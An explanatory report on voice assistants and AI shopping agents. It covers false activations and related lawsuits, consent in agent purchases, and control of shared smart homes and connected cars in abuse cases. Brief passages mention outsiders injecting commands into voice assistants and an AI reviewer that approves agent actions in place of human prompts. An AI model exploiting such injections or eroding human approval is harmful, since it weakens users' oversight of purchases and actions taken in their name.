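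Even a low error rate produces many incidents across a large number of devices. The plaintiffs' evidence pointed to hundreds of millions of false activations since Alexa's launch. Even if only one in a hundred million led to a chain of errors like the one in Portland, it would have happened several times. Amazon was probably right to call that chain unlikely, but an unlikely event can still be foreseeable.

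Both studies tested assistants before companies connected them to large language models. A language model processes what people say after the wake word, so it does not by itself change how often a speaker wakes up, but it could change how the speaker responds once awake. A model might correctly treat a remark about hardwood floors as not addressed to the assistant. It might also treat as a request a fragment of conversation that an older assistant would have rejected because it matched no known intent. The 2020 measurements do not show which effect is larger.

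People have also begun to sue over newer devices. In October 2026, a user of Meta's AI glasses alleged that they had recorded several of his conversations even though he had not said the trigger words, according to Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*.

### Remedies, tested against the three incidents

A speaker that accepted commands only from enrolled voices would probably have ignored both Patton and the Burger King employee. It would not have helped in Portland, because the voices belonged to the family. Like wake-word detection, speaker recognition has to balance two errors. Software that requires a close match will reject an owner with a cold, but software that accepts a loose one may confuse two sisters, or a father and his adult son. Children are even harder to recognize because their voices keep changing, so a profile from last year may no longer fit.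 Schönherr and colleagues note that speaker recognition is not meant for security, and that a similar voice or a recording can fool it.

These mistakes do little harm when the assistant is choosing a playlist. They matter more if a parent relies on the feature to keep a child from unlocking the front door, or if a grandmother whose voice nobody enrolled needs to call for help. A reasonable compromise is to let anyone ask for the weather but require a recognised voice for requests that could cost money or expose private information.

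A company that learns its customers' voices to prevent one privacy complaint can face another, because recognising people means storing data about their voices. In Illinois, where a state law protects biometric information, a federal judge has certified a class action by residents for whom Amazon created an Alexa voiceprint since June 2014. The two sides had not settled by early October 2026 and had scheduled mediation for 29 October, according to Levine (2025), in *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit*.

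Lights and tones let people notice an unintended activation and interrupt it. Schönherr's group confirmed that the Echo they tested sent sound to Amazon only while its light was on. The other speakers' network traffic followed the same pattern, except for one from the Chinese company Xiaomi, which seemed to upload near misses with its light off. Even an accurate light is of limited use, because people rarely watch their speakers and a rejected activation lasts only a second or two. People can hear a tone while looking elsewhere, but they may miss it in a noisy room. If Amazon's account of Portland is right, the family kept talking about floors even though the Echo had asked two full questions aloud.

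Asking for confirmation before consequential acts has a mixed record. The need to say "yes" probably prevented purchases in San Diego, since Patton's remark did not supply the answer. In Portland, the Echo asked for confirmation but misheard an answer in the same background conversation that had caused the earlier errors. Spoken confirmation is weak protection when the device is mishearing people. A tap on a phone would be much stronger, because stray conversation cannot produce one. Requiring a tap every time someone wanted a lamp switched on would defeat the purpose of a voice assistant, so it makes most sense for sending recordings, spending money and opening doors.

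Companies can also make speakers ignore broadcast audio. Amazon does this with acoustic fingerprints, which are short digital summaries of known sounds. The Echo that Schönherr's group examined stored 50 of them, mostly for Amazon's own advertisements, and received about 40 new ones a week. Amazon's servers check against a larger collection. For live television, which Amazon can't fingerprint in advance, the servers check for a sudden peak in activations with the same sound and signal the devices to stop.

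This remedy best fits the San Diego and Burger King cases, and it requires nothing from the owner. But an advertiser can change the recording, and a peak shows up only after many speakers have woken. The researchers also found that the software sometimes reported a match with a commercial that was not in its database. The Echo regularly sends Amazon a list of the fingerprints it has matched, which the company could use to work out what people watch. Fingerprints don't prevent a private conversation from waking a speaker, and they don't stop a deliberate attack that uses a new sound. Researchers have shown that outsiders can inject commands into voice assistants.

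### What Apple, Google and Amazon have had to answer for

People in the United States have brought class actions against all three companies over unintended activation. Apple and Google settled their cases while denying wrongdoing.

| Company | Where the case stands | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | $95 million settlement, approved in September 2025; an appeal ended that November | About $8 per device, for up to five devices |
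| Google | $68 million settlement, approved on 13 October 2026 | An estimated $18 to $56 for buyers, and $2 to $10 for people recorded by mistake |
| Amazon | Judge dismissed the class claim on 31 March 2026; plaintiffs have asked him to restore it | None ordered |

Apple's settlement covers US owners of Siri devices whose private conversations Apple obtained, or shared with others, after an unintended Siri activation between September 2014 and the end of 2024. *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out these terms. ClaimDepot's *Apple Siri $95 Million Privacy Class Action Settlement* gives the date the appeal ended, and 9to5Mac reported that payments were well below the $20 per device claimants might have expected.

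About 1.49 million people filed claims against Google, and their lawyers will receive a third of the settlement fund, according to *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026). Before the settlement, Judge Beth Labson Freeman had allowed only buyers of Google's devices to sue as a class, mainly for breach of contract, and had refused to certify a class of people the devices had recorded by mistake. This helps explain why buyers receive more, although the people recorded suffered the more obvious intrusion.

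The *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2026) defines a "False Accept" as a recording that a device makes and sends because it detected a wake word that nobody spoke. Burger King's advertisement caused no False Accepts under that definition, because its actor did say "OK, Google". All three lawsuits also concern recordings, and the money compensates people for losing some privacy, whether or not the speaker then sent a message or tried to buy something.

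The Amazon case examines who has agreed to what in the most detail. It began with two groups, people who had registered an Alexa device and people who lived with one that somebody else had registered. In July 2025 Judge Robert Lasnik let the first group sue as a class under Washington's consumer protection law. He refused the second group because it had no way to work out how many recordings Alexa had made of each person, according to MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025).

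In March 2026 Lasnik dismissed the first group's claim too. Amazon had told customers during registration that false activations happen, so he found no deception there. He was willing to assume that Amazon had been misleading about keeping such recordings before 2019, but no plaintiff had shown that they read what Amazon wrote. The plaintiff in the Key Largo case faced a similar difficulty with a manual that McGee never opened. The group asked Lasnik in April to reinstate the claim, and Amazon opposed this in May, according to Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*.

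People who had not registered a device did better, though only as individuals. Amazon argued that its terms bind everyone who uses Alexa under a customer's account. Lasnik disagreed for those still in the case, partly because using the device requires "no sign-in, no voice authentication". Because the speaker obeys any voice, someone who talks to it is not claiming to be the customer, so Amazon cannot treat that person as having accepted the customer's contract.

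One man lost his claim because he had authorised his wife to register a device for them both. Three other people may continue with claims under state and federal wiretap laws. One of them, Lorlie Tesoriero, can sue under Washington law only over recordings from before the lawsuit began in 2021. Lasnik reasoned that she had implicitly consented to later recordings because she knew about false activations by then and kept living with the device. This is harsh on someone whose husband bought the speaker. It also means that a company may reduce its liability by explaining the problem well, even its liability to people who had no say in whether the device was there.

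Federal wiretap law forbids only intentional interception, so the federal claims may depend on what counts as intentional. Amazon says false activations are accidents, but it sold the devices knowing that about one in a hundred recordings would result from a false activation. Lasnik left it to a jury or judge at trial to decide whether such recordings are intentional. If they are, any company that sells a speaker with a wake word is at risk of liability, since no threshold eliminates false activations without making the speaker ignore its owner. If they are not, the federal claims fail despite what Amazon knew, because federal wiretap law does not impose the strict liability that a tiger's owner bears.

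## Assistants that buy and run errands for a household

It can be clear who gave a voice assistant a command but unclear what that person authorised. Someone who says "wash these quickly" has not chosen a temperature, and someone who asks for paper towels has not agreed to a brand or a price. The software chooses these details, and if it chooses badly, the household ends up with a ruined sweater or an unwanted parcel.

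### Four ways to ask for a wash

*Accountability-Aware Design of Voice User Interfaces for Home Appliances* (Kianzad, Kim and colleagues, 2021) studied whom people hold accountable when a voice-controlled washing machine makes a mistake. The researchers came from the University of British Columbia and from Samsung, which was developing such machines. They defined accountability as an obligation or willingness to take ultimate responsibility for the outcome of a task, including a delegated one. A person can be in charge of a task without being accountable in this sense. This definition is close to answering for a machine, but the study measured only whom people considered accountable.

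The team first surveyed 43 owners of smart appliances and conducted ten interviews. The answers suggested that accountability depends on how complicated the task is, how ambiguous the command is, and whether the speaker set up the appliance or relies on the person who did.

For the main study, 15 people who buy appliances for their households watched videos of four kinds of voice control.

| Type | What happens in the video | Who chooses the settings |
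|---|---|---|
| Automation | The user asks for a result, such as a quick wash, and the machine announces what it will do | The machine |
| Recommendation | The user describes the clothes and the machine offers two options | The user, without an explanation |
| Instruction | The machine guides the user in examining the clothes and gives reasons for each option | The user, with an explanation |
| Command | The user states the settings and the machine gives no advice | The user |

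Each participant saw every type twice, once with muddy everyday clothes and once with wine stains on a valuable wool sweater. The wash failed every time. Participants then ranked the four types by how accountable the machine was for the failure, and eight of them gave interviews.

They held the machine less accountable under command than under automation or recommendation. The difference between command and instruction was statistically clear only for the simple wash. Instruction, automation and recommendation did not differ reliably from one another, so they blamed a machine that only gave advice about as much as one that chose the settings itself.

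Kianzad and colleagues draw two further conclusions from weaker evidence. They write that people held the machine less accountable when it justified its suggestions, but their test found no significant difference between instruction and recommendation. They also write that automation pleases users but attracts blame. The differences in satisfaction were small enough to be due to chance, so the evidence for this trade-off comes mostly from the interviews.

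The researchers advise designers to adapt the amount of guidance to the task and the user, to give reasons when a mistake would have serious consequences, and to explain less as people learn to use the machine. This is sensible, since a wrong setting can ruin a wool sweater. But they also want to avoid leaving the system "(and its designers) accountable for mistakes", which is a different goal from preventing them. One participant said that after detailed instructions a failure "should be your fault instead of the machine". Blaming the user is fair if explanations lead people to choose better settings. The videos could not show whether they do, because the wash failed whatever the user chose.

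People may also blame the user when the assistant acts on its own initiative. In *Addressing Accountability in Highly Autonomous Virtual Assistants*, Galdon and Wang asked 50 people from 14 countries who was accountable in eight cases where an assistant had started a task for the user and something went wrong. On average, 38.75 percent chose the user, 20.5 percent the designer, 17.75 percent the algorithm and 15.75 percent the company that owned the platform.

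This surprised the researchers, but it partly reflects the options they offered. The user was one option, while the system's side was split into three. Overall, 54 percent chose one of those three. In the case closest to shopping, where the user lost money, 66 percent did. When the user lost a job, 74 percent chose the user. Galdon and Wang published only short labels for the cases, so it is hard to say why the answers differed.

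### What assistants can buy and book

Alexa+, Amazon's newer assistant, now comes free with a Prime membership, according to Hively's *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (2026). A spoken order first puts a product in the customer's cart. The customer then follows prompts to place the order, and must finish some purchases in the app or on the website, according to Amazon's *Place Orders with Alexa*. Whoever is speaking, the order uses the account's default address and payment settings, according to Amazon's *What Do I Need to Place Orders with Alexa?*

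An Alexa account holder can switch on a four-digit code for voice purchases, according to Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa*. The account holder can also turn voice purchasing off or limit it to recognised voices. That limit does not cover Kindle books, Audible, Prime videos, Alexa add-ons or Amazon Pay transactions (Amazon, *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*).

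Alexa+ can also buy tickets, request rides and reserve restaurant tables through other companies. The company providing the service emails a confirmation to the address on the Amazon account, and the customer has to take any problem to that company, according to Amazon's *How Third-Party Services Work with Alexa+*.

Other purchases need no command at the time. Alexa for Shopping, the assistant in Amazon's app and website, can track a product and buy it with the default payment method once it reaches a price the customer has set. According to Amazon, the assistant can also add pet food or detergent to the cart on a schedule, but the customer still checks out. *Alexa for Shopping can now auto-buy items when prices drop* (Volvoikar, 2026) instead calls these recurring purchases. A customer can also ask the assistant to reorder everything the household used to make pumpkin pie, and the software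 has to work out which products those were.

OpenAI's Dots, personal agents that keep working in the background, request broader permissions. Users connect their apps and define what a dot may do on its own, and OpenAI runs a separate check before the dot acts, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that dots can also sign in to websites with stored passwords, and that a new activity view lets users stop or redirect a task. For apps connected to ChatGPT in general, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings that range from asking before every action to never asking. Some actions, including purchases and sending emails, may need extra review.

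To buy something through ChatGPT Wallet, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a fingerprint, Face ID or a similar check. Users must also be at least 18, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*. Shopify's Shop, an app for buying from many online stores, also accepts orders from personal agents. By default, the user reviews the order and pays, but the user can let the agent buy on its own, according to Shopify's *Using Shop with personal AI agents*.

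| Purchase | What the user approves in advance | What the user approves at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken order to Alexa | Nothing | The order, by following prompts |
| Alexa restocking on a schedule | The products and the schedule | The cart, at checkout |
| Alexa buying at a target price | The product and the price | Nothing |
| A dot paying with ChatGPT Wallet | The card and what the dot may do | The items, total and card |
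| An agent buying through Shop | The connection to the account | The order, unless the user has waived this |

### A seven-year-old orders a $200 castle

Suppose a seven-year-old girl asks the kitchen speaker for a toy castle. Alexa describes a $200 one and asks whether to order it, and she says yes. Her mother, who holds the account, has never set a voice code, and the default payment method is a debit card. The mother finds out when the castle arrives. No American court appears to have decided a case like this, so a court would have to apply laws written for other situations.

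Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, a person can make a contract with an electronic agent. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program that starts an action, or responds to one, without a person reviewing it. Alexa fits this definition, so a shopper can make a contract through Alexa even if no Amazon employee sees the order.

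But the Act attributes an order to a person only if it was that person's act, and the girl placed this one. Amazon could argue that the mother had authorised her, or had led Amazon to reasonably believe she had by leaving voice purchasing on without a code. The argument would be stronger if the girl had ordered things before and her mother had paid without complaint. If the argument fails, Amazon has at most a contract with a seven-year-old, and American law generally lets children cancel their contracts.

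Amazon might instead call Alexa the mother's own agent, since it acted through her account. Under the Act's official comments, an electronic agent is a tool, and whoever employs it is responsible for the results. This rule works well for a bot that buys from an unrelated shop, because the user clearly employs it. It is less clear who employs Alexa, because Amazon runs it and is often also the seller.

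**Can the mother undo it as a mistake?** The Act lets an individual cancel an order that resulted from her own error in dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must report the error promptly, return the goods as instructed, and not have used or benefited from them. A seller cannot use its terms to remove this right.

The rule would probably not help here, because the girl made no error, since she wanted a castle and got one, and Alexa's question gave her a chance to say no. The rule suits somebody who accidentally orders eleven castles instead of one. It fits awkwardly even when Alexa mishears a request, because the software made the error, and the Act leaves such cases to the ordinary law of mistake. A seller therefore has a strong legal reason to have its assistant ask for confirmation, whether or not the right person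 answers.

**Can an account holder get money back from the bank?** Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from bank accounts, covers debit cards. It counts a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the account holder started it without actual authority and the account holder got no benefit from it. But the definition excludes transfers by anyone the account holder gave a card, code or other means of access. The official commentary applies this exclusion even to a relative who spends more than the account holder allowed, until the account holder tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers.

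A bank could argue that the mother gave her daughter a means of access to the bank account by linking her card to the kitchen speaker and letting the girl use it. The mother could reply that she only let the girl play music. If she is right and sends the castle back, so that she has had no benefit, the transfer looks unauthorised. If the linked card were a credit card, a different federal law would limit her loss to $50, but only if the girl lacked even apparent authority, which depends on what the mother had led others to believe.

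Amazon's conditions of use make customers responsible for activity under their accounts and require a parent's involvement when a child uses the service. Judge Lasnik's ruling in the Alexa recordings case suggests that the girl did not accept these terms merely by speaking, but her mother accepted them when she opened the account. The terms help Amazon on the contract question, but they cannot take away the mother's rights under Regulation E. Other companies limit their responsibility more explicitly; Shopify, for example, states that Shop is not responsible for how a customer's agent follows instructions.

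The closest precedent for a regulator stepping in is the Federal Trade Commission's 2014 case against Amazon over children buying virtual items inside apps on their parents' accounts. Amazon required no password for these purchases when it introduced them in November 2011, and from March 2012 it required one only for single charges above $20. In 2016 a federal judge held that Amazon had unfairly billed account holders without their informed consent. Both sides dropped their appeals in 2017, which made more than $70 million of charges potentially eligible for refunds.

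The principle that the account holder must consent helps the mother, because a child's "yes" to a speaker is no more the account holder's consent than a child's tap on a tablet. Amazon's position is stronger than it was in the earlier case, because it offers a code and Alexa asks before ordering. But the code is off by default, and many parents will think of it only after a child has ordered something. The case also concerned a practice that affected many customers, and the law behind it does not let a parent sue over one order.

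In practice, the mother would probably send the castle back. After the San Diego doll's house broadcast in 2017, Amazon said customers could return physical products ordered through Alexa free of charge. The legal uncertainty matters more for things nobody can return, such as a used ticket or a digital purchase. A parent writing for Tom's Guide reported that the children had bought an "extreme fart extension" for Alexa. The Federal Trade Commission's case was about digital purchases of this kind, and Amazon's limit to recognised voices does not cover them.

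Much of this argument is unnecessary under European law. In the EU and Britain, consumers can generally cancel an online or other distance purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, though they may have to pay the return postage. The mother would therefore not need to prove who spoke. Sellers must also make sure that the consumer explicitly accepts an obligation to pay; otherwise the consumer is not bound. Whether a child's "yes" meets that requirement is as uncertain as it is in America, but this hardly matters if the castle can be returned. The right to cancel does not solve the hardest cases either, because it has exceptions, including perishable goods and many digital purchases once the download has begun.

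### What each remedy costs the user

A remedy that annoys people every day is worth having only if it prevents a lot of harm, and the available remedies differ greatly in how much harm they prevent for the annoyance they cause.

| Remedy | Cost to the user | Effect on the castle order | Effect on a misheard order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken code | Saying four digits for every purchase | Stops it, unless the girl has overheard the code | Usually stops it |
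| Spending limit | None below the limit, an extra step above it | Stops it | Stops it only if the item is expensive |
| Reading back the item and price | A few seconds per order | None, because the girl says yes | Lets an attentive user catch it |
| Delay with cancellation | A later delivery and a message to read | Gives the mother time to cancel | Gives the user time to cancel |
| Log of the request and confirmation | None at the time, but a stored record of what people said | Helps her prove what happened | Shows what the software heard |

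A spoken code is little trouble for a household that orders by voice once a month. But people say the code aloud, so a child who lives there will probably learn it. Approval on the account holder's phone avoids this problem but takes longer.

A spending limit restricts the extra step to purchases large enough to cause financial harm. If the mother had required approval on her phone for orders above $50, she could still have ordered toothpaste by voice, but the castle would have needed her approval. The limit should apply to total spending over a week or a month as well as to each order. Under Amazon's 2012 rule for apps, a child could have made ten purchases of $19 each without entering a password.

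Reading back the order helps catch misunderstandings, but it doesn't show whether the speaker has the authority to place it. The assistant also has to include the details that matter, such as the price, the seller and the payment card. "I'll order the castle, is that right?" is much less useful without them.

A delay works for most physical goods, because waiting an hour does little harm to an order due on Thursday. It does not work for a taxi or for tickets to a concert that is selling out. Customers can already say "Cancel my order" to Alexa, but the mother can only do so if she knows about the order. A message to her phone with a cancel button would make the delay useful.

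The legal questions about the castle depend heavily on facts that only the assistant recorded. A log prevents nothing by itself, but it can preserve those facts. It should include the words the software recognised, any voice profile it matched, the item and price it read out, and the reply. A confirmation email typically records what somebody bought, but not who asked for it. The company should routinely give the account holder a copy of the log, since it may be the opposing side in a dispute over a purchase, as Tesla was when the Key Largo plaintiffs needed its data. The log also exposes what other people in the home have said, which is a reason to store the purchase request but not the conversation around it.

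### Prompts that nobody reads

The usual objection to confirmations is that people who see too many approve them without thinking. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence of a related problem among programmers. They report that frequent approval prompts frustrate users of OpenAI's coding agent, and that some switch to a mode with no prompts.

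OpenAI instead had a second AI agent review the actions that would have needed the user's approval. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 would have interrupted the user. The reviewing agent approved 713 of them and refused seven. The coding agent found a safer alternative for four of the seven, so only three reached the user. If the reviewer judged correctly, a person who approved all 720 prompts without reading them would have been right 99 percent of the time, and being right that often encourages people to keep approving without reading.

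A household buys things far less often than a coding agent runs commands, and a price is easier to judge than a line of code. The risk that people approve requests without checking them is therefore lower for a weekly grocery order than for an agent that also sends emails, books tables and signs in to websites all day. The risk is greatest when every request produces the same prompt, whether the purchase is $4 or $200. Spending limits help because they make prompts rare enough that people notice them.

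An automatic reviewing agent can check whether a purchase matches the user's instructions, but a company that earns money from the sale should not be the only one to decide that. This drawback matters more in shopping than in programming. A prompt that people approve by habit may still protect the seller, because it counts as an opportunity to correct an error under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. The user then takes on more of the blame without gaining much control, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

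*OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects its users to delegate more of each purchase over time. If they do, the instructions they give in advance will matter more than the prompt at the end. "Spend up to $50 a week on groceries, and ask me before buying anything else" leaves little doubt about what the user authorised, whereas "Keep the kitchen stocked" could cover many kinds of purchase.

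## Shared homes and cars where one person holds the account

The mother in the castle example held the account, so she had to deal with an order somebody else placed. People who live with a device but do not hold the account have a different problem, because the account holder, even from another city, can often turn off the heating, unlock the front door, look through a camera or play back what people have said to the speaker. Someone at home who sees the lights go out cannot tell whether a timer, a fault or a person switched them off.

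### The person who wanted the devices

In many homes, one person chooses the devices, installs them and decides who else may use them. *Who's In Control?* (Geeng and Roesner, 2019) calls this person the "smart home driver". The study had 18 participants, according to *A Survey of User Perspectives on Security and Privacy* (2022), so it is better evidence of what can happen in a shared home than of how often it does. *On the Principle of Accountability* (Urquhart and Chen, 2020) summarises the findings. Drivers were usually men, and they were more interested than the rest of the household in learning how the devices worked. The others relied on them to change anything, and needed them most when something broke.

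Partners disagreed about whether to give outsiders such as cleaners a door code. Some roommates controlled the temperature through an app the others did not use. Siblings locked each other's media accounts as a punishment, and parents competed with their children over what an Amazon Echo played.

In a smart home, the account changes who wins old family arguments about heating and music. Anyone can turn up a dial on the wall, but if the heating runs from an app, a roommate without the app has to ask someone who has it.

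Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021), in *We Just Use What They Give Us*, call the people who add functions to a smart home "pilot users" and the rest "passenger users". The imbalance between them can arise unintentionally. Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues (2026), in *Control in Context*, studied how owners cope with devices controlled by several apps. One man told them that if he added a routine in one of his apps, his wife could not change it. Pattnaik, Li and Nurse (2024), in *Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments*, point out that researchers have paid much less attention to unrelated people who share a home than to families.

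### Seven households try an app for several users

A fairer app might solve part of the problem. In *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, Zeng and Roesner (2019) built one with five kinds of restriction and tested it for about a month with 19 people in seven households around Seattle. The households were couples, roommates and families with children, and they mostly used the app to control lights and sensors.

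| Restriction | How it worked |
|---|---|
| Role | Each person was an admin, a child or a guest, and only admins could change the settings |
| Allowed users | Only the people on a list could operate the device |
| Location | A person had to be at home, or near the device, to operate it |
| Supervision | A restricted person could operate the device while an authorised person was nearby |
| Permission | A restricted person could send a request, which a more privileged user approved or refused on the spot |

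Most households experimented with the restrictions for a few days and then chose the loosest setting. Only one, a flat of three roommates, kept any device restricted. Each roommate had sole control of her own bedroom light, and none ever tried to switch another's on or off.

People most often dropped the restrictions because they trusted the people they lived with. They did not expect a partner or roommate to play with the lights from the office, and they often wanted to turn off remotely a light they had left on themselves. The settings also took a lot of work. Parents asked for location rules that applied to the nanny or the children but not to themselves, so Zeng and Roesner added a separate setting for each person. One family had 14 devices, which would mean 56 location settings for four people instead of 14. The mother who wanted to restrict her nanny never set the nanny up on the app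 because it was too much effort.

One woman gave her husband the role of "child" because he had once caused confusion by pairing some devices several times. This was a practical choice in a friendly household, but a controlling spouse could use the same setting to deny a partner access. Zeng and Roesner call such features dual use. People could also easily bypass the restrictions by voice. One participant let her mother-in-law operate the house through an Echo, which had full access to the devices and did not check who was speaking.

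The app also sent notifications that named the device, what had changed and, where possible, who had changed it. Fourteen participants left all the notifications on. Some used them to check that the doors were shut, but nobody reported learning anything new about the others or feeling they had less privacy. However, the app could not report when a camera or voice assistant was recording, which people might have minded more. A configuration mistake during the study may also have exposed the records to outsiders.

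Zeng and Roesner deliberately studied people who got on well, and recruited them through advertisements aimed at smart-home enthusiasts. Their results are good evidence that such people have little use for restrictions, but not that the same is true of people who cannot rely on the account holder's goodwill.

### Domestic workers under their employers' cameras

A live-in domestic worker may depend on the account holder for her wages, her bed and her right to stay in the country. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao, 2026) examines this situation in Jordan, where most domestic workers are migrant women. Under the country's sponsorship system, they cannot resign, change employers or leave the country without the employer's written approval. The researchers reanalysed 30 interviews from 2022 and conducted 28 more in 2025, 16 of them with earlier interviewees.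 They spoke to householders, workers, officials, labour lawyers and activists.

Between the two rounds, Jordan passed a data protection law. The law made people more aware of privacy, but it is unclear how its protections apply inside a private home. Householders justified monitoring their workers as a matter of security in 2022, and by 2025 they were also describing it as legal. Workers found ways to resist, but the risk of losing their jobs limited what they could do.

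The interviews cannot show how many employers monitor their workers, or whether the law led anyone to install a camera. Household devices also changed over those three years. But the shift in how employers justified monitoring suggests that when a privacy law does not say what an employer may record in the home, the employer decides, and the worker has little power to object.

European law may give people in the home stronger rights. Urquhart and Chen argue that courts have narrowed the exemption for private households, so someone who runs a smart home may share legal responsibility for its data with the manufacturer. A flatmate or grandparent could then ask that person for a copy of the data. Such a request might settle a dispute between reasonable people, but someone who is afraid of the account holder is unlikely to make one.

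### When the account holder is an abusive partner

In 2018 Nellie Bowles of The New York Times described how abusers were using smart-home devices, based on more than 30 interviews with victims, lawyers, shelter workers and others. One woman's air conditioner kept switching off, another's front-door code changed every day, and a third heard her doorbell ring when nobody was there. Zeng and Roesner note that abusers can pass off remote commands as automatic behaviour. A victim who complains may then seem confused to others and even to herself.

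Abusers often need no technical skill to track and threaten their partners. Urquhart and Chen cite research by Diana Freed and others, who found that abusers do this with functions they are authorised to use. An analysis for the California Senate says that abusers increasingly use connected devices in homes and vehicles to harass victims who have already escaped.

Nobody has a reliable count of how often people are abused through a thermostat or a car. Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, reported that 72 percent of the women who used its services in 2019 had experienced abuse through technology. That figure includes phones and social media and covers only women who had already sought help, so it cannot show how common abuse through home devices or cars is. Reuters' *An abused wife took on Tesla over tracking tech. She lost* (2023) examined two cases involving Tesla's app but could not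 estimate how many there were. Lawyers and private investigators told Reuters they knew of others but would not give details, to protect their clients.

### The woman who sued Tesla

In one of the two cases, a San Francisco couple bought a Tesla Model X in January 2016 and put both names on the title. The husband made himself the administrator of the car's account and added his wife as a driver, so she could not remove him without his password. They separated in August 2018. A family court judge later found that he had repeatedly abused her physically, which he admitted, and sexually, which he denied.

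Over the following months, she said, she often returned to the car to find its doors open, its suspension settings changed or its charging turned off. She also found a metal baseball bat on the back seat, the one her husband had used to threaten her. Staff at a Tesla service centre tried but failed to disconnect the car from the internet. She asked Tesla to disable her husband's account and to give her the records of remote access. Tesla replied that it could not remove a co-owner. According to a service manager's testimony, one of the company's lawyers said that her husband's name first had to come off the title.

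In May 2020 a police sergeant asked Tesla for the same records. A service manager told him they were available for only seven days after the events, and the investigation stalled.

The woman sued her husband that year and later added Tesla, accusing it of negligently leaving his access in place despite a restraining order. Tesla argued that she had no proof he had used the app to stalk her, and that the order did not require the company to do anything. Her husband denied tracking her. In 2022 Judge Curtis Karnow ruled for Tesla. He wrote that both spouses had a right to use the technology, that it was unclear how Tesla could have checked her allegations, and that "a jilted partner might fabricate misuse charges to punish the other". She settled with her husband in 2023 on undisclosed terms.

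Karnow's concern is reasonable, since a service manager cannot investigate a marriage. But Tesla's argument about proof was weak, because the best proof would have been Tesla's own records, which the woman said she had been requesting since 2018. A fault could have opened the door, and someone with a key could have left the bat. The records would have shown whether anyone had sent the car a command, and when. Tesla also said it had no company-wide policy for stalking allegations, so its staff had to improvise.

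In the other case, Renée Izambard said her husband's comments showed that he knew where she had been. She had her own access to the car's settings, so she turned off its internet connection without having to ask Tesla for help.

### Cutting off a phone line or a car

Congress dealt with a similar problem for mobile phones in the Safe Connections Act of 2022. The act lets a survivor who shares a phone plan with an abuser ask the phone company to move her line, and those of anyone in her care, off the plan. She must submit evidence of the abuse, such as a police report, a protective order or a signed statement from a counsellor, but the law doesn't require a conviction. The company must normally act within two business days. It may not charge a fee or ask the account holder for approval, and she can keep her number.

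The California Legislature's *SB-1394 Access to connected vehicle service* (2024) notes that the Act does not cover vehicles. This state law set up a comparable procedure for cars from 1 July 2025.

1. The driver follows a link on the manufacturer's website titled "How to disconnect remote vehicle access".
2. She submits the vehicle identification number and proof that she legally possesses the car. The proof can be the title, or a divorce decree, restraining order or other court order that awards her the car.
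3. The manufacturer emails her a confirmation with a reference number, and tells her if anything is missing.
4. Within two business days of receiving a complete request, it ends the other person's remote access. It may not charge her or seek the account holder's approval.
5. It explains how to open her own account, and may not give the other person any data generated after the cut-off.

The law deals with Karnow's objection by requiring the driver to prove a right to the car. She doesn't have to prove that anyone abused her, so the manufacturer doesn't have to decide who is telling the truth. The San Francisco woman's name was on the title, so she could probably have ended her husband's access within days.

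Two business days can mean that a request sent on a Friday evening takes until Tuesday, and a committee of the California Assembly (2024) worried that this was too slow for someone who needs the car to escape. The procedure also doesn't help a woman who has no court order and whose husband alone is on the title.

The law's other remedy is faster and requires no proof of ownership. A driver inside the car must be able to turn off location tracking immediately, without an app or a password, though the manufacturer may ask for the mobile number on the account. The car must not alert the account holder, and only a driver inside it can turn tracking back on. As passed in 2024, the law required this from July 2026 in existing cars that can add the function through a software update, and from 2028 in all new connected cars with location tracking. The switch covers only location, so the account holder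 may still be able to unlock the doors or sound the horn until the manufacturer ends their access.

Drivers outside California may benefit too. According to The Record's *California passes car data privacy law to protect domestic abuse survivors*, carmakers typically build models they can sell in many markets. General Motors told Reuters in 2023 that its OnStar app already let any driver, owner or not, hide the car's location.

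### An equivalent for the home

Two California senators proposed similar protection for household devices in 2024. Senate Bill 1000 would have let survivors cut off an abuser's access to internet-connected devices, according to The Markup's *Car tracking can enable domestic abuse* (2024). A successor, Senate Bill 50, became law in October 2025, but the federal Act still covers only phone lines.

Disputes over who controls an account are harder to settle for a home than for a car. A court can award a car to one spouse, who then has no reason to let the other track it. But two people who still live together both have a right to use the heating and the front door, and a company has no good basis for choosing between them. Removing an account may also disable the routines and door codes that depend on it, including those an abuse survivor uses.

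### Warnings and quick removal can both backfire

The 2024 version of Senate Bill 1394 requires a car, from 2028, to show the people inside when somebody outside has used its remote access. This would have helped the San Francisco woman, who had to guess why her car kept changing. A similar signal in a home could show who turned off the heating.

If every user of a smart home receives the same notifications, an abusive account holder learns when his partner gets up, opens the door and leaves. The carmakers' trade group raised the same risk in 2021 when it opposed a broad duty to give California car owners their location data, warning that an abuser could request data about another driver of the same car. The group had a commercial interest in disclosing less, but the risk is real. A safer design would tell the people in the room about remote commands without sending the remote user a record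 of what those people do.

Ending surveillance can alert the person who is watching. Senate Bill 1394 forbids the car to send an alert when the driver hides its location, but anyone who checks the app every evening will notice that the car has disappeared from the map. An unplugged speaker shows up as offline. The manufacturer's confirmation email is also a risk if the abuser can read the survivor's messages. Some survivors may be safer leaving the tracking on until they have somewhere to go, so they should choose when to turn it off.

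Quick removal creates the opposite problem, because an abuser can use it first. How easily depends on what proof each remedy requires.

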